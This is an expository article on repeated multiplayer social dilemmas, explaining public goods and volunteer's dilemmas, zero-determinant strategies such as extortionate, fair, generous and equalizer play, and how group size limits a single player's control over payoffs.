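# Extortion and reciprocity in repeated games with more than two players

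## What changes when a repeated dilemma has more than two players?

A social dilemma is a situation in which each person gains by acting selfishly, whatever the others do, but everyone would be better off if nobody did. In *Social Dilemmas*, Dawes (1980) gave the example of pollution alerts in Eugene, Oregon, when officials ask residents to walk or cycle. One car adds almost nothing to the smog, so each resident does better to drive, but when they all drive, they all breathe the smog.

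In a repeated dilemma, the same people face the same choice many times and can see what happened last time, so each can make their behaviour depend on what the others did. A player who cooperates as long as the others do is practising reciprocity. A player can also reward the others' cooperation just enough to keep it coming while always staying ahead of them, which game theorists call extortion. Most of the theory of both was developed for two-player games, but many real dilemmas have more participants. One example, which Pinheiro, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2014) had in mind in *Evolution of All-or-None Strategies in Repeated Public Goods Dilemmas*, is governments negotiating cuts in greenhouse gases year after year. Only part of the two-player theory carries over to such groups, mostly because a player has only one move with which to answer several people at once.

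### The payoffs of a single round

Let *n* be the number of players in the group. In each round every player either cooperates or defects, and a player's payoff depends on that choice and on how many of the other *n* − 1 players, the co-players, cooperate. Call that number *j*, and write $a_j$ for the payoff of a cooperator and $b_j$ for the payoff of a defector. Hilbe, Wu and colleagues (2015), in *Evolutionary performance of zero-determinant strategies in multiplayer games*, count a game as a social dilemma if it meets these conditions:

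1. $a_{j+1} \ge a_j$ and $b_{j+1} \ge b_j$. Nobody loses when one more co-player cooperates.
2. $b_{j+1} > a_j$. In a group that contains both cooperators and defectors, the defectors earn more. (The indices differ because a cooperator who sees *j* others cooperating belongs to a group with *j* + 1 cooperators, and a defector in that group sees all of them.)
3. $a_{n-1} > b_0$. Everyone prefers universal cooperation to universal defection.

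The standard example of a dilemma with more than two players is the public goods game. Each cooperator contributes an amount *c* to a common pot, the pot is multiplied by a factor *r* (more than 1 but less than *n*), and all *n* players share it equally, including those who contributed nothing. When *j* of the other players cooperate, a cooperator's payoff is $a_j = rc(j+1)/n - c$ and a defector's is $b_j = rcj/n$.

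With four players, *r* = 2 and *c* = 1, each contribution of 1 adds 2 to the pot, which is split equally, giving each player 0.5. Contributing therefore lowers a player's own payoff by 0.5, whatever the others do, but raises the group's total by 1. Each player earns 1 if all four contribute and 0 if nobody does. A lone defector earns 1.5, and a lone contributor loses 0.5.

Some group dilemmas are less regular. In the volunteer's dilemma, one player who bears the cost gives everyone the benefit, and further volunteers add no benefit. With a benefit of 2 and a cost of 1, the two games compare as follows.

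| Number of co-players who cooperate | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods game, cooperator | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Public goods game, defector | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Volunteer's dilemma, cooperator | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Volunteer's dilemma, defector | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Both games satisfy all three conditions, and in both each player gets 1 if everyone cooperates and 0 if everyone defects. They have little in common when only some players cooperate. In the public goods game, defecting yields 0.5 more in every column. In the volunteer's dilemma, a player who expects nobody else to volunteer does better to volunteer, so the game falls outside the older, stricter definition that Dawes used, which requires defection to yield more whatever the others choose. The group does best in the public goods game when all four players contribute. In the volunteer's dilemma one volunteer is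 enough, and the group does best by taking turns, which gives each player an average of 1.75.

### Repetition, strategies and equilibrium

Theorists often assume the game goes on forever and measure a player's success by the average payoff per round. In another version, the game continues after each round with a fixed probability. Pinheiro and colleagues set this probability at 0.96, for an average of 25 rounds.

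A strategy is a complete rule for what to do after anything that may have happened. Such rules can be arbitrarily complicated, so researchers mostly study players who look back one round only. A memory-one strategy gives the probability of cooperating from the player's own last move and the number of co-players who just cooperated. There are two possible moves and *n* possible counts, from 0 to *n* − 1, so a list of 2*n* probabilities describes the whole strategy:

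$$p = (p_{C,n-1}, \dots, p_{C,0};\; p_{D,n-1}, \dots, p_{D,0})$$

For four players, the list has eight entries. Eight zeros give ALLD, the strategy of always defecting, and eight ones give ALLC, always cooperating. The entries depend on how many players cooperated, not on which ones, so a player using the list reacts the same way to a single defection by a stranger as to one by a known free-rider.

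When everyone uses a memory-one strategy, the probabilities for the next round depend only on the last round, so the game is a Markov chain. A round with *n* players has $2^n$ possible outcomes, since each player either cooperates or defects, and the strategies determine how likely each outcome is to follow any given one. These transition probabilities determine what share of rounds each outcome takes up in the long run, and weighting the payoffs by those shares gives each player's average. The table of transition probabilities has 16 entries for two players, 256 for four and more than a million for ten. This growth is one reason the theory of group games lagged behind. Hilbe and colleagues put the practical limit for such simulations at between five and ten players.

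The usual test of whether a pattern of play can last is whether it is a Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which no player can raise their own payoff by changing strategy alone. If the public goods game lasts one round, its only Nash equilibrium is for everyone to defect. In a one-round volunteer's dilemma, any outcome with exactly one volunteer is an equilibrium, because quitting would lower the volunteer's payoff from 1 to 0 and joining in would lower anyone else's from 2 to 1.

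### What repetition does for a pair

With two players, the list shrinks to four numbers: the probabilities of cooperating after both cooperated, after only the co-player defected, after only the player defected, and after both defected. Tit-for-Tat, which copies the co-player's last move, is (1, 0, 1, 0). Generous Tit-for-Tat is (1, *x*, 1, *x*), where *x* is the chance of forgiving a defection. Win-stay lose-shift (WSLS) is (1, 0, 0, 1). A player using it repeats a move that earned a high payoff and switches after a low one, which in the two-player dilemma means cooperating only after both players made the same move.

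Strategies like these can make cooperation an equilibrium. The general result is called the folk theorem. Each player has a floor, the lowest payoff to which the others can hold that player. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) starts from a version in which any feasible combination of average payoffs above everyone's floor can arise in a Nash equilibrium of the infinitely repeated game, provided the players care enough about the future.

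The theorem also holds for groups, as the four-player public goods game shows. Suppose all four players contribute until someone fails to, after which nobody ever contributes again. A payoff in the next round is worth δ times as much as the same payoff now, with δ below 1. A player who defects gets 1.5 once and 0 from then on, while a player who keeps contributing gets 1 in every round, worth 1/(1 − δ) in total. Defecting brings no gain if δ is at least 1/3, so even rather impatient players can sustain full cooperation.

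The threat in this example is credible, because once everyone else has stopped contributing, a player does best to stop too. Harsher punishments may hurt the players who carry them out, who then need a reason to go through with them. Fudenberg and Maskin proved that with two players, the whole range of outcomes can still be sustained when threats must be credible. For three or more players they needed an extra condition, roughly that the players' payoffs can vary independently of one another, so that a group can reward the punishers afterwards without rewarding the offender. The public goods game meets this condition but does not really need it, because universal defection is both the harshest punishment available and an equilibrium of the single round.

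The theorem does not determine which equilibrium the players will reach. Universal defection in every round remains one. In another, three players in the four-player game contribute forever while the fourth never does. The contributors earn 0.5 per round and the free-rider 1.5, while everyone earns 0 under universal defection. If everyone defects permanently once a contributor quits, a δ of 1/2 is enough to keep the three contributing. This cannot happen with two players, because a lone contributor in a two-player public goods game loses money every round and would do better to stop. A group therefore has more ways to cooperate than a pair, and some of them are quite unfair.

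Even with two players, then, repetition makes cooperation possible but doesn't determine whether players cooperate. That depends on other factors, such as how players learn or copy one another. Nowak (2026), in *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, simulated populations whose members play repeated two-player games, imitate those who earn more and occasionally try new strategies. In populations of 100 where new strategies were rare, many prisoner's dilemmas stayed at low payoffs. In the same games, populations of 1,000 with a mutation rate of 1 per cent reached the maximum payoff in every simulated prisoner's dilemma when players used memory-one strategies.

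### One move for everyone

Dawes reports the game theorist Henry Hamburger's result that a dilemma whose payoffs rise in parallel straight lines, as in the public goods game, is equivalent to a set of two-player prisoner's dilemmas, one against each co-player. In the four-player example, a contribution costs the contributor 0.5 and brings 0.5 to each of the three others. Three separate games would have the same effect if cooperating in each cost 1/6 and gave the partner 1/2, a generous benefit of three times the cost. In separate games a player could use Tit-for-Tat against each partner, but in the group the player has to make the same move in all three.

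Adding players most directly weakens punishment. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo contribute and Dev does not. If Ana responds by withholding her own contribution, Dev loses 0.5, but Ben and Cleo each lose 0.5 too. Two thirds of the harm falls on bystanders, and in a group of eleven it would be nine tenths. Anyone who only counts contributions will also see Ana's protest as free-riding and may respond to that. Dawes pointed out that each player in a pair knows with certainty what the other did, whereas a defector in a group may stay anonymous. Pinheiro and colleagues observe that group members find it hard to tell whom to reciprocate towards. Even if Ana knew who had defected, she could not punish only Dev as long as withholding is her only means of punishing and everyone shares the pot equally. The threat is weaker still in the volunteer's dilemma. Any player can secure a payoff of 1 by volunteering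 in every round, so the others cannot push that player below what universal cooperation pays.

The same sharing also weakens rewards. In a pair, each player has what Dawes called "total reinforcement control" over the other, since one player's choice decides everything the other receives beyond the results of their own move. In the public goods game, one contribution raises each co-player's payoff by *rc*/*n*. With *r* = 2 and *c* = 1, that is 0.5 in a group of four, 0.25 in a group of eight and 0.1 in a group of twenty. Suppose Dev considers contributing in the hope that others will respond in kind. Contributing lowers Dev's payoff by *c*(1 − *r*/*n*), and each co-player who responds raises it by *rc*/*n*, so Dev breaks even when *n*/*r* − 1 of them respond. That is one co-player in the group of four, three in the group of eight and nine in the group of twenty.

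Part of this dilution comes from the public goods game itself, where a fixed multiplication factor is shared among more players as the group grows, but some dilution remains even when the benefit per head stays constant. Dawes describes a "give some" game in which each of five players either keeps 8 dollars or gives 3 dollars of the experimenter's money to each of the other four. All five earn 12 dollars if everybody gives and 8 if everybody keeps. Each co-player controls only 3 of the 12 dollars that a player can receive from others, so giving up the 8 dollars pays only if at least three of the four give in response. Dawes allowed for some mutual influence in groups of three or four and expected little in larger ones. The simulations of Hilbe and colleagues, with *r* = 2, fit this expectation. In groups of eight, when one player kept to a fixed strategy and the others adapted, the others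 behaved much the same whatever that strategy was, except that they exploited an unconditional cooperator.

### Copying, mistakes and averages

In a two-player game, Tit-for-Tat means doing what the other player did in the last round. But suppose Ana has three co-players and two of them contributed. If she requires all of them to have contributed, she defects. If she requires only one, or a majority, she contributes. She might also contribute with a probability of two thirds, matching the share of co-players who did. With one co-player, all these rules are the same. Pinheiro and colleagues call players who cooperate once the number of contributors reaches some threshold "generalized reciprocators". The choice of threshold has large effects on how a group deals with mistakes.

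If one of two Tit-for-Tat players defects by accident, they then alternate, with one defecting while the other cooperates. In the two-player public goods game, this gives them half the payoff of full cooperation until a second mistake happens to get them both cooperating again. Four players who each contribute only if all three others did in the previous round do much worse. If Dev defects once by accident, Ana, Ben and Cleo all defect in the next round, while Dev, who saw three contributors, contributes. Everyone has now seen at least two defectors, so all four defect from then on. A single accidental contribution cannot restore cooperation, because each of the other players still sees two defectors.

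Four players who are content with one contributor have the opposite problem. Nobody reacts to Dev's slip, so cooperation continues. But nobody would react if Dev stopped contributing for good, and Dev could then collect 1.5 in every round. The group version of WSLS, which Pinheiro and colleagues call "all-or-none", avoids both problems because after a slip everyone defects for one round and then cooperates again.

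Mistakes are also more common in larger groups because there are more people to make them. Pinheiro and colleagues compared group sizes using an error rate of 5 per cent, meaning that each player does the opposite of what they intended 5 per cent of the time. At that rate, at least one player makes a mistake in about 10 per cent of rounds with two players, 19 per cent with four and 40 per cent with ten.

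Finally, a player in a group can earn more than the co-players do on average and still earn less than one of them, which is impossible in a pair. Suppose Ben and Cleo always contribute, Dev never does, and Ana contributes in every second round. Ana averages 0.75 per round, Ben and Cleo 0.25 each, and Dev 1.25. The other three together average about 0.58, so Ana beats the average but earns much less than Dev. Everyone in a public goods game takes the same share of the pot, so two players' payoffs differ only by what they contributed, and whoever contributes less earns more. This matters for extortion because a single player in a group can fix a relation between their own payoff and the average payoff of the co-players. An extortioner in a public goods game never falls below that average, but one who contributes at all will earn less than a co-player who never does.

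## How can one player fix the relation between its payoff and the others'?

In a two-player repeated game, one player can set the other's average payoff to a chosen value, or can tie the two averages together so that the other always gains, say, a third as much. Both are possible whatever strategy the other player uses. Press and Dyson (2012) proved this in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*. Until then, game theorists had generally assumed that no single player could decide how the gains are shared, because everybody's payoff depends on what everybody does.

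In the usual prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one cooperates, the cooperator gets 0 and the defector 5. Suppose one player, the extortioner, cooperates with probability 11/13 after both cooperated, 1/2 after only the co-player defected, 7/26 after only the extortioner defected, and 0 after both defected. By the two-player formula in Chen, Wang and Fu (2022), *The Geometry of Zero-Determinant Strategies*, the extortioner's average gain over the mutual-defection payoff of 1 is always three times the co-player's. If the co-player cooperates in every round, the extortioner averages 3.73 and the co-player 1.91. The co-player can't do better than that, and it can't lower the extortioner's payoff without lowering its own. Press and Dyson write that an adapting co-player's best response is "to accede to the extortion".

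Dyson gave Press the credit, saying "I don't really understand game theory, I just did the math" in *On "Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Contains Strategies That Dominate Any Evolutionary Opponent"*, the online magazine Edge's introduction to the paper. Dyson also joked there that the winning strategy is to go to lunch. The joke fits because a player who has chosen the four probabilities has no more decisions to make.

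In *Zero-Determinant Strategies in the Iterated Public Goods Game*, Pan, Hao and colleagues (2014) extended the result to public goods games with more than two players. *Zero-determinant alliances in multiplayer social dilemmas* (Hilbe, Traulsen and colleagues, 2014) extended it to every multiplayer dilemma that meets the three payoff conditions given earlier, including the volunteer's dilemma. Its proof rests on an observation by the mathematician Ethan Akin about how often a player switches between cooperating and defecting.

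### Akin's lemma

Suppose Ana plays a very long game. Every time she switches from contributing to not contributing, she has to switch back before she can do it again. So over the whole game, the numbers of switches in the two directions can differ by at most one. This holds for any player in any game with two possible moves.

To turn this into a statement about strategies, we can compare Ana's strategy *p* with Repeat, *p*<sup>Rep</sup>, which contributes with probability 1 if it contributed in the last round and 0 if it did not. After a round in which Ana contributed, *p* − *p*<sup>Rep</sup> is therefore minus the probability that she stops. After a round in which she did not contribute, it is the probability that she starts. By Akin's lemma, the average of *p* − *p*<sup>Rep</sup> over a long game is zero.

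The proof takes two lines. Let $q_t$ be the probability that Ana contributes in round *t*. Her strategy determines $q_{t+1}$ from the outcome of round *t*, so

$$q_{t+1} - q_t = \mathbb{E}_t\left[\,p - p^{\text{Rep}}\,\right],$$

where the right-hand side is the expected value over the possible outcomes of round *t*. When we add this up over rounds 1 to *T*, all the terms in the middle cancel and only $q_{T+1} - q_1$ remains. Both are probabilities, so the sum lies between −1 and 1 however long the game lasts. Dividing by *T* gives an average that shrinks to zero.

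The calculation makes no assumption about the co-players. Even if they remember the entire game or conspire against Ana, her own switches still have to balance.

Until recently, the lemma needed the assumption that the share of rounds taken up by each outcome settles down in the long run. Some simple strategies prevent this. Ueda (2026), in *Performance of Zero-determinant Strategies in Repeated Games without Discounting*, gives the example of a player who alternates between blocks of cooperation and defection, each three times as long as the last. The share of rounds in which this player cooperates keeps swinging between about a quarter and three quarters. Ueda's proof, which the calculation above follows, doesn't need the assumption because it bounds the sum directly.

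### From switches to payoffs

By Akin's lemma, the long-run average of *p* − *p*<sup>Rep</sup> is zero. Ana controls *p*, and if she chooses it so that *p* − *p*<sup>Rep</sup> is proportional to a combination of payoffs, the long-run average of that combination must also be zero.

Let $g_i$ be Ana's payoff in a given round and $g_{-i}$ the average payoff of her co-players in the same round. She chooses three numbers, *s*, *l* and φ, and sets

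$$p = p^{\text{Rep}} + \phi\left[(1-s)(l - g_i) + g_i - g_{-i}\right].$$

Write $\pi_i$ and $\pi_{-i}$ for the averages of the same two payoffs over the whole game. By Akin's lemma the bracket must average to zero, so $(1-s)(l-\pi_i) + \pi_i - \pi_{-i} = 0$, or

$$\pi_{-i} = s\,\pi_i + (1-s)\,l.$$

The relation is a straight line. The co-players can choose where on the line the group ends up, but they cannot leave it. A strategy of this form is called a zero-determinant (ZD) strategy.

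Ana can put the rule into practice without seeing anyone's payoff, because her own move and the number of cooperating co-players *j* determine all the payoffs in the round. In the public goods game a defector always earns exactly *c* more than a contributor in the same round. If Ana contributed, the *n* − 1 − *j* defectors among her co-players each earned *c* more than she did, and if she defected, the *j* contributors each earned *c* less. With $a_j$ and $b_j$ as the payoffs of a contributor and a defector, her probabilities of contributing next are

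$$p_{C,j} = 1 - \phi\left[c\,\frac{n-1-j}{n-1} + (1-s)(a_j - l)\right]$$

$$p_{D,j} = \phi\left[c\,\frac{j}{n-1} - (1-s)(b_j - l)\right].$$

For other dilemmas the same formula works once the actual gap between a defector's and a cooperator's payoff replaces *c*.

The name "zero-determinant" comes from Press and Dyson's proof, which Pan and colleagues extended to groups. The proof starts from the table of transition probabilities between outcomes. Any player's long-run payoff is a ratio of two determinants, which are numbers calculated from such a table. After some rearrangement, one column of the table depends only on Ana's strategy and another contains the payoffs. If Ana makes her column equal to a combination of payoffs, the determinant for that combination has two identical columns. The determinant is therefore zero, and so is the long-run value of the combination. The proof works directly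 only when everyone uses a memory-one strategy. In the journal version, *Zero-Determinant Strategies in Iterated Public Goods Game* (2015), Pan and colleagues added a theorem that a player with a longer memory has no advantage over players with short ones, and they described the proof by Hilbe and colleagues as more intuitive.

Ana loses little by looking back only one round. In *Expectation-enforcing strategies for repeated games*, Dimou and McAvoy (2025) studied which payoff relations a player can enforce with strategies of any complexity when future payoffs count for less than present ones. They proved that, among relations in which the players' payoffs add up, a player who reacts only to the opponent's last move can enforce any that a more complicated strategy can.

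### What the three numbers do

The slope *s* is how much the co-players' average payoff changes when Ana's payoff changes by one unit. With *s* = 0.8, they gain 0.8 on average for every 1 she gains. With *s* = 1, they gain as much as she does on average, and with *s* = 0, their average payoff stays the same whatever she gets.

The two sides earn the same at the baseline payoff *l*, because putting $\pi_i = l$ into the equation of the line gives $\pi_{-i} = l$. Each player also earns *l* if everyone uses the same ZD strategy and *s* is below 1.

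The number φ sets how strongly Ana reacts in each round, but it has no effect on which relation she enforces because it does not appear in the equation of the line. Hilbe and colleagues call it the convergence factor because it affects how fast payoffs approach the line. By Ueda's bound, the sum of the expected deviations from the relation, over any number of rounds, is at most 1/φ. In the four-player example below, φ is 1/0.9, so the sum is at most 0.9, and after 90 rounds the average deviation is at most 0.01. With a φ of 0.1, the same guarantee would take 1,000 rounds.

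She cannot choose the numbers freely, because every entry in the formula has to be a probability between 0 and 1. The range she can choose from depends on the group's size and the game.

### Fair, extortionate, generous and equalizer strategies

The four classes of ZD strategy that researchers discuss most differ only in *s* and *l*. Their effects are easiest to see in the same four-player public goods game, with *r* = 2 and *c* = 1, where each player earns 1 if everyone contributes and 0 if nobody does.

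A fair strategy has slope 1, so the term with *l* vanishes and the relation becomes $\pi_{-i} = \pi_i$. Its user therefore earns the co-players' average payoff. The simplest fair strategy is proportional Tit-for-Tat (pTFT), which cooperates with a probability equal to the share of co-players who cooperated in the last round, *j*/(*n* − 1). Setting *s* = 1 and φ = 1/*c* in the formula gives pTFT. With one co-player, it is ordinary Tit-for-Tat.

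We can also see why pTFT is fair in the public goods game without the formula. If Ana contributes with a probability equal to the share of others who just contributed, then in the long run she contributes as often as the average co-player. Payoffs in this game differ only by what each player has contributed, so she also earns the average. Threshold rules lack this property. Suppose again that Ben and Cleo always contribute and Dev never does. If Ana requires three contributors, she never contributes and earns 1, while the others average 0.33. If she requires only two, she always contributes and earns 0.5, while the others average 0.83. With pTFT she contributes in two thirds of the rounds, and she and the others both average 0.67. Hilbe and colleagues remark in their 2014 preprint that game theorists had paid little attention to pTFT and had mostly studied threshold rules.

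An extortionate strategy takes the mutual-defection payoff as its baseline and has a slope between 0 and 1. In the public goods game *l* is then 0 and the relation is $\pi_{-i} = s\,\pi_i$. With *s* = 0.8, the co-players together average 80 per cent of what the extortioner earns. Its inverse, 1/*s* = 1.25, is the extortion factor. (Pan and colleagues measure extortion against the co-players' total gain, not their average gain, so their ratios for the same strategy are smaller by a factor of *n* − 1.)

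Suppose Ana uses such a strategy with φ = 1/0.9, and she and one co-player contributed in the last round. Her payoff was $a_1 = 0$, so the term with the slope is zero. Two of her three co-players earned 1 more than she did, so the co-players' average was 2/3 above her payoff. She contributes again with probability 1 − (2/3)/0.9, or 0.26. If she had defected while one co-player contributed, her payoff would have been 0.5. The bracket would then be 0.2 × (0 − 0.5) + 1/3 = 0.233, and dividing by 0.9 gives 0.26 again. This value of φ is the largest that keeps all the entries between 0 and 1, and with it Ana's own last move doesn't affect her probability of contributing. That probability is 0, 0.26, 0.52 or 0.78 after 0, 1, 2 or 3 co-players contributed.

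Hilbe and colleagues chose φ = 1 instead in the 2014 preprint. Their extortioner contributes with probabilities 0.1, 0.33, 0.57 and 0.8 after contributing and 0, 0.23, 0.47 and 0.7 after defecting. These probabilities differ from those of the other version but give the same payoffs. Against three players who always contribute, both versions contribute in seven out of nine rounds in the long run.

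A generous strategy also has a slope between 0 and 1, but its baseline is the mutual-cooperation payoff, here 1. The co-players' average payoff falls short of 1 by only 80 per cent as much as the generous player's does. With φ = 1/0.9 again, Ana contributes with probability 0.22, 0.48, 0.74 or 1 after 0, 1, 2 or 3 of her co-players contributed. She therefore never breaks off full cooperation, and she sometimes contributes even after a round in which nobody else did.

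The extortioner's listed probabilities are always 7/9 of the share of co-players who contributed, so she contributes 7/9 as often as the average co-player. The generous player withholds her contribution 7/9 as often as the average co-player does, and so contributes more often.

An equalizer has slope 0, so the relation becomes $\pi_{-i} = l$. Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund described such strategies for the two-player game in 1997, fifteen years before Press and Dyson. In the four-player game, the only average that a single player can fix for the others is 0.5. Ana can do this by contributing with a probability equal to the share of her co-players who did not contribute. She then contributes more often when they contribute less, which keeps their average at 0.5. Her own payoff depends entirely on what they do, and is 1.5 if they always contribute and −0.5 if they never do.

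Unconditional strategies also fit the formula, even though they don't respond to what the other players do. In the four-player game, ALLD enforces the relation $\pi_{-i} = \pi_i/3$, because the others' contributions raise the defector's payoff and, to a smaller degree, their own average. With only two players, the slope for ALLD is negative, because the co-player's contributions raise the defector's payoff and lower the co-player's own.

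| Strategy in the four-player game | Baseline *l* | Slope *s* | Probability of contributing after 0, 1, 2, 3 co-players did |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLD | 0 | 1/3 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Extortionate | 0 | 0.8 | 0, 0.26, 0.52, 0.78 |
| pTFT (fair) | any | 1 | 0, 0.33, 0.67, 1 |
| Generous | 1 | 0.8 | 0.22, 0.48, 0.74, 1 |
| ALLC | 1 | 1/3 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| Equalizer | 0.5 | 0 | 1, 0.67, 0.33, 0 |

In every row the probability changes by the same amount with each additional contributor. Hilbe and colleagues proved in 2015 that a memory-one strategy in the public goods game is a ZD strategy exactly when it has this property and the difference between the probability after contributing and the probability after defecting is the same for every number of contributors. Three numbers then determine the whole list, however long it is, so a strategy picked at random is almost never a ZD strategy. With three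 or more players, WSLS is not a ZD strategy, because its probability of contributing jumps from 0 to 1 when the last missing contributor joins in.

Ana responds to how many of the others contribute. If her response changes in equal steps with that number, her average response depends only on the average number of contributors, so it makes no difference whether the others contribute steadily, in turns or all at once. If she responds to a threshold instead, the timing also affects her average response.

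The names of the classes fit the public goods game better than some other dilemmas. In the volunteer's dilemma with a benefit of 2 and a cost of 1, a group can earn more when only some members volunteer than when all do. Suppose Ana uses the generous strategy with *l* = 1 and *s* = 0.8, Ben always volunteers, and Cleo and Dev never do. Ana volunteers in one round out of six and earns 1.83, while the other three average 1.67. The relation holds, since 0.8 × 1.83 + 0.2 = 1.67, but Ana, the "generous" player, comes out ahead because her payoff is above the baseline *l*. Hilbe and colleagues therefore limit their claim that generous players earn no more than the average to games where universal cooperation is the best outcome for the group.

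### Several ZD players in one group

If all *n* players use ZD strategies, each of them imposes one linear equation on the payoffs, which gives *n* equations for *n* unknown payoffs. Hilbe and colleagues solved them. Give each player *i* a weight

$$\kappa_i = \frac{(n-1)(1-s_i)}{1+(n-1)s_i}$$

and let *L* be the average of all the players' baselines, weighted by κ. Their solution then simplifies to

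$$\pi_i = L + \kappa_i\,(L - l_i),$$

and *L* turns out to be the average payoff of the whole group. Each player pulls the group towards their own baseline, and the weight κ measures how hard. A player with slope 1 has weight 0 and doesn't pull at all.

In the four-player game, a slope of 0.8 gives a weight of about 0.18. If one extortioner plays with three generous players, all with that slope, the weighted average of their baselines is 0.75. The extortioner earns 0.88 and each generous player 0.71, which is 80 per cent of 0.88. If the extortioner plays with three pTFT players instead, they have no weight, so only the extortioner's baseline of 0 counts. The extortioner contributes a little less than the others did, they follow, and contributions dwindle until everybody defects and earns nothing. If a generous player takes the extortioner's place, the three pTFT players end up contributing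 in every round, and all four players earn 1.

An extortioner who is guaranteed to do at least as well as the average may still do poorly, because the strategy fixes only how the payoffs relate to each other, and their size depends on who else is in the group.

### Beating the average without beating everyone

Against three players who always contribute, Ana's extortioner contributes in 78 per cent of rounds. She earns 1.11 and each of the others earns 0.89, which is 0.8 × 1.11, as expected. This looks like extortion between two players.

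If Ben always contributes while Cleo and Dev never do, Ana's payoff still has exactly the same relation to the others' average, but their individual payoffs differ widely.

| Ana's strategy | Share of rounds in which Ana contributes | Ana | Ben (ALLC) | Cleo and Dev (ALLD), each | Average of Ben, Cleo and Dev |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extortionate, *s* = 0.8 | 0.26 | 0.37 | −0.37 | 0.63 | 0.30 |
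| pTFT | 0.33 | 0.33 | −0.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Generous, *s* = 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.26 | −0.26 | 0.74 | 0.41 |

As an extortioner, Ana earns more than the others' average of 0.30, but Cleo and Dev each earn 0.63, which is 0.26 more than she does. She loses that 0.26 by contributing in about a quarter of the rounds. In the same table, the fair player treats nobody equally, and the generous player earns less than the average but still much more than Ben.

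With two players, the average is just the opponent's payoff, so the extortioner never falls behind. The formula of Chen and colleagues implies that the opponent in a conventional prisoner's dilemma never falls below the mutual-defection payoff either. In the group of four, Ben would get 0 if everyone defected, but he gets −0.37 when he contributes alongside two free-riders and an extortioner. The extortioner's relation limits only how low the others' average payoff can fall, and the free-riders' gains keep that average above zero.

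Because the relation involves only the co-players' average payoff, extortion in a group may not give each co-player a reason to cooperate. A lone opponent gains whenever the extortioner gains and therefore does best by cooperating. In a group, the co-players as a whole do best if all of them cooperate in every round, which Hilbe and colleagues call a "collective best reply" in their 2014 preprint. But one co-player may do better by defecting. Suppose Ben, Cleo and Dev all contribute and earn 0.89 each, and then Dev stops. Ana, the extortioner, responds by contributing in 52 per cent of rounds, down from 78 per cent. Her response lowers Dev's payoff by only 0.13 per round, less than the 0.5 Dev saves by not contributing. Dev's payoff rises to 1.26, Ana's falls to 0.74, and Ben's and Cleo's fall to 0.26 each. The co-players' average falls from 0.89 to 0.59, as the relation requires.

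## How much control is left in large groups, short games and noisy ones?

A ZD player enforces a relation by correcting the last round. If the co-players' average payoff in that round lay below the line $s\,g_i + (1-s)\,l$, Ana becomes more likely to contribute, and if it lay above the line, she becomes less likely to. But her probabilities have to stay between 0 and 1. If she has just contributed and the co-players are still below the line, she would need a probability above 1 to lift them. If she has just defected and they are still above it, she would need a probability below 0. She can therefore enforce a relation only if it meets two conditions:

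1. In any round in which Ana contributes, the co-players' average is on or above the line, however many of them contribute.
2. In any round in which she defects, their average is on or below the line.

In an endless game this is also enough, because she can choose φ small enough to keep every probability within bounds. For slopes below 1, the two conditions together are

$$\max_{j}\left[b_j - \frac{j\,(b_j-a_{j-1})}{(n-1)(1-s)}\right] \;\le\; l \;\le\; \min_{j}\left[a_j + \frac{(n-1-j)(b_{j+1}-a_j)}{(n-1)(1-s)}\right],$$

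where *j* runs from 0 to *n* − 1, the fraction on the left is zero for *j* = 0, and the one on the right is zero for *j* = *n* − 1. The left side comes from the rounds in which Ana defects and the right side from those in which she contributes.

In an endless game, a fair relation always passes the test, because a contributor never earns more than the others' average and a defector never earns less. Group size restricts the other three classes.

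### Extortion in larger groups

In the public goods game, suppose Ana defects while *j* of her co-players contribute. She earns *rcj*/*n*, and the co-players on average earn *cj*/(*n* − 1) less than that. An extortioner's line is $\pi_{-i} = s\,\pi_i$, so the second condition requires

$$\frac{rcj}{n} - \frac{cj}{n-1} \le s\,\frac{rcj}{n}, \qquad\text{that is}\qquad s \ge 1 - \frac{n}{r(n-1)}.$$

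The other condition holds for every slope between 0 and 1. The bound has an effect only when *n* exceeds *r*/(*r* − 1). With *r* = 1.2, an extortioner in a group of up to six can take any multiple of the others' average gain. With *r* = 2, the largest extortion factor is 4 in a group of three, 3 in a group of four and about 2.3 in a group of eight, and it never drops below 2, however large the group. In general, the largest factor never drops below *r*/(*r* − 1).

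At the bound, Ana's defection leaves the co-players exactly on the line no matter how many of them contribute, so she never has a reason to start contributing, and once she has defected she defects forever. The harshest extortion in a public goods game is therefore plain free-riding, and an extortioner who does contribute can enforce only a smaller multiple. The more she extorts, the less she rewards the others for contributing. In the four-player game with *r* = 2, lowering the slope from 0.8 to 0.5 cuts an extortioner's contributions from 7/9 to 1/3 of the average co-player's rate, and at a slope of 1/3 she plays ALLD.

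A free-rider can earn more in a larger group even as the factor falls. It earns 1.33 against two steady contributors, who earn 0.33 each, and 1.9 against nineteen, who earn 0.9 each. The ratio shrinks because one missing contribution lowers each of the others' payoffs by only 0.1 in the group of twenty.

Pan and colleagues found the same kind of ceiling and conclude that raising *r* is an effective protection against extortion. It does limit the ratio. In a group of four, raising *r* from 1.5 to 3 lowers the largest extortion factor from 9 to 1.8. But it also doubles what a free-rider earns from three contributors, from 1.13 to 2.25. Pan and colleagues also note that an extortioner who enforces a very large ratio at a low *r* will not earn much, since the others have little reason to cooperate.

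### Fixing the others' payoff

An equalizer has to cancel out whatever the co-players do to their own average. In the public goods game with *c* = 1, going from no contributions to full contributions raises the co-players' average by *r*(*n* − 1)/*n* − 1. Ana can offset this only by withdrawing her own contributions, which lowers their average by at most *r*/*n*. She can succeed only if

$$\frac{r(n-1)}{n} - 1 \le \frac{r}{n}, \qquad\text{that is}\qquad n \le \frac{2r}{r-1}.$$

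With *r* = 2, the limit is four players. In a group of eight, the co-players can change their own average payoff by 0.75, while Ana can change it by only 0.25.

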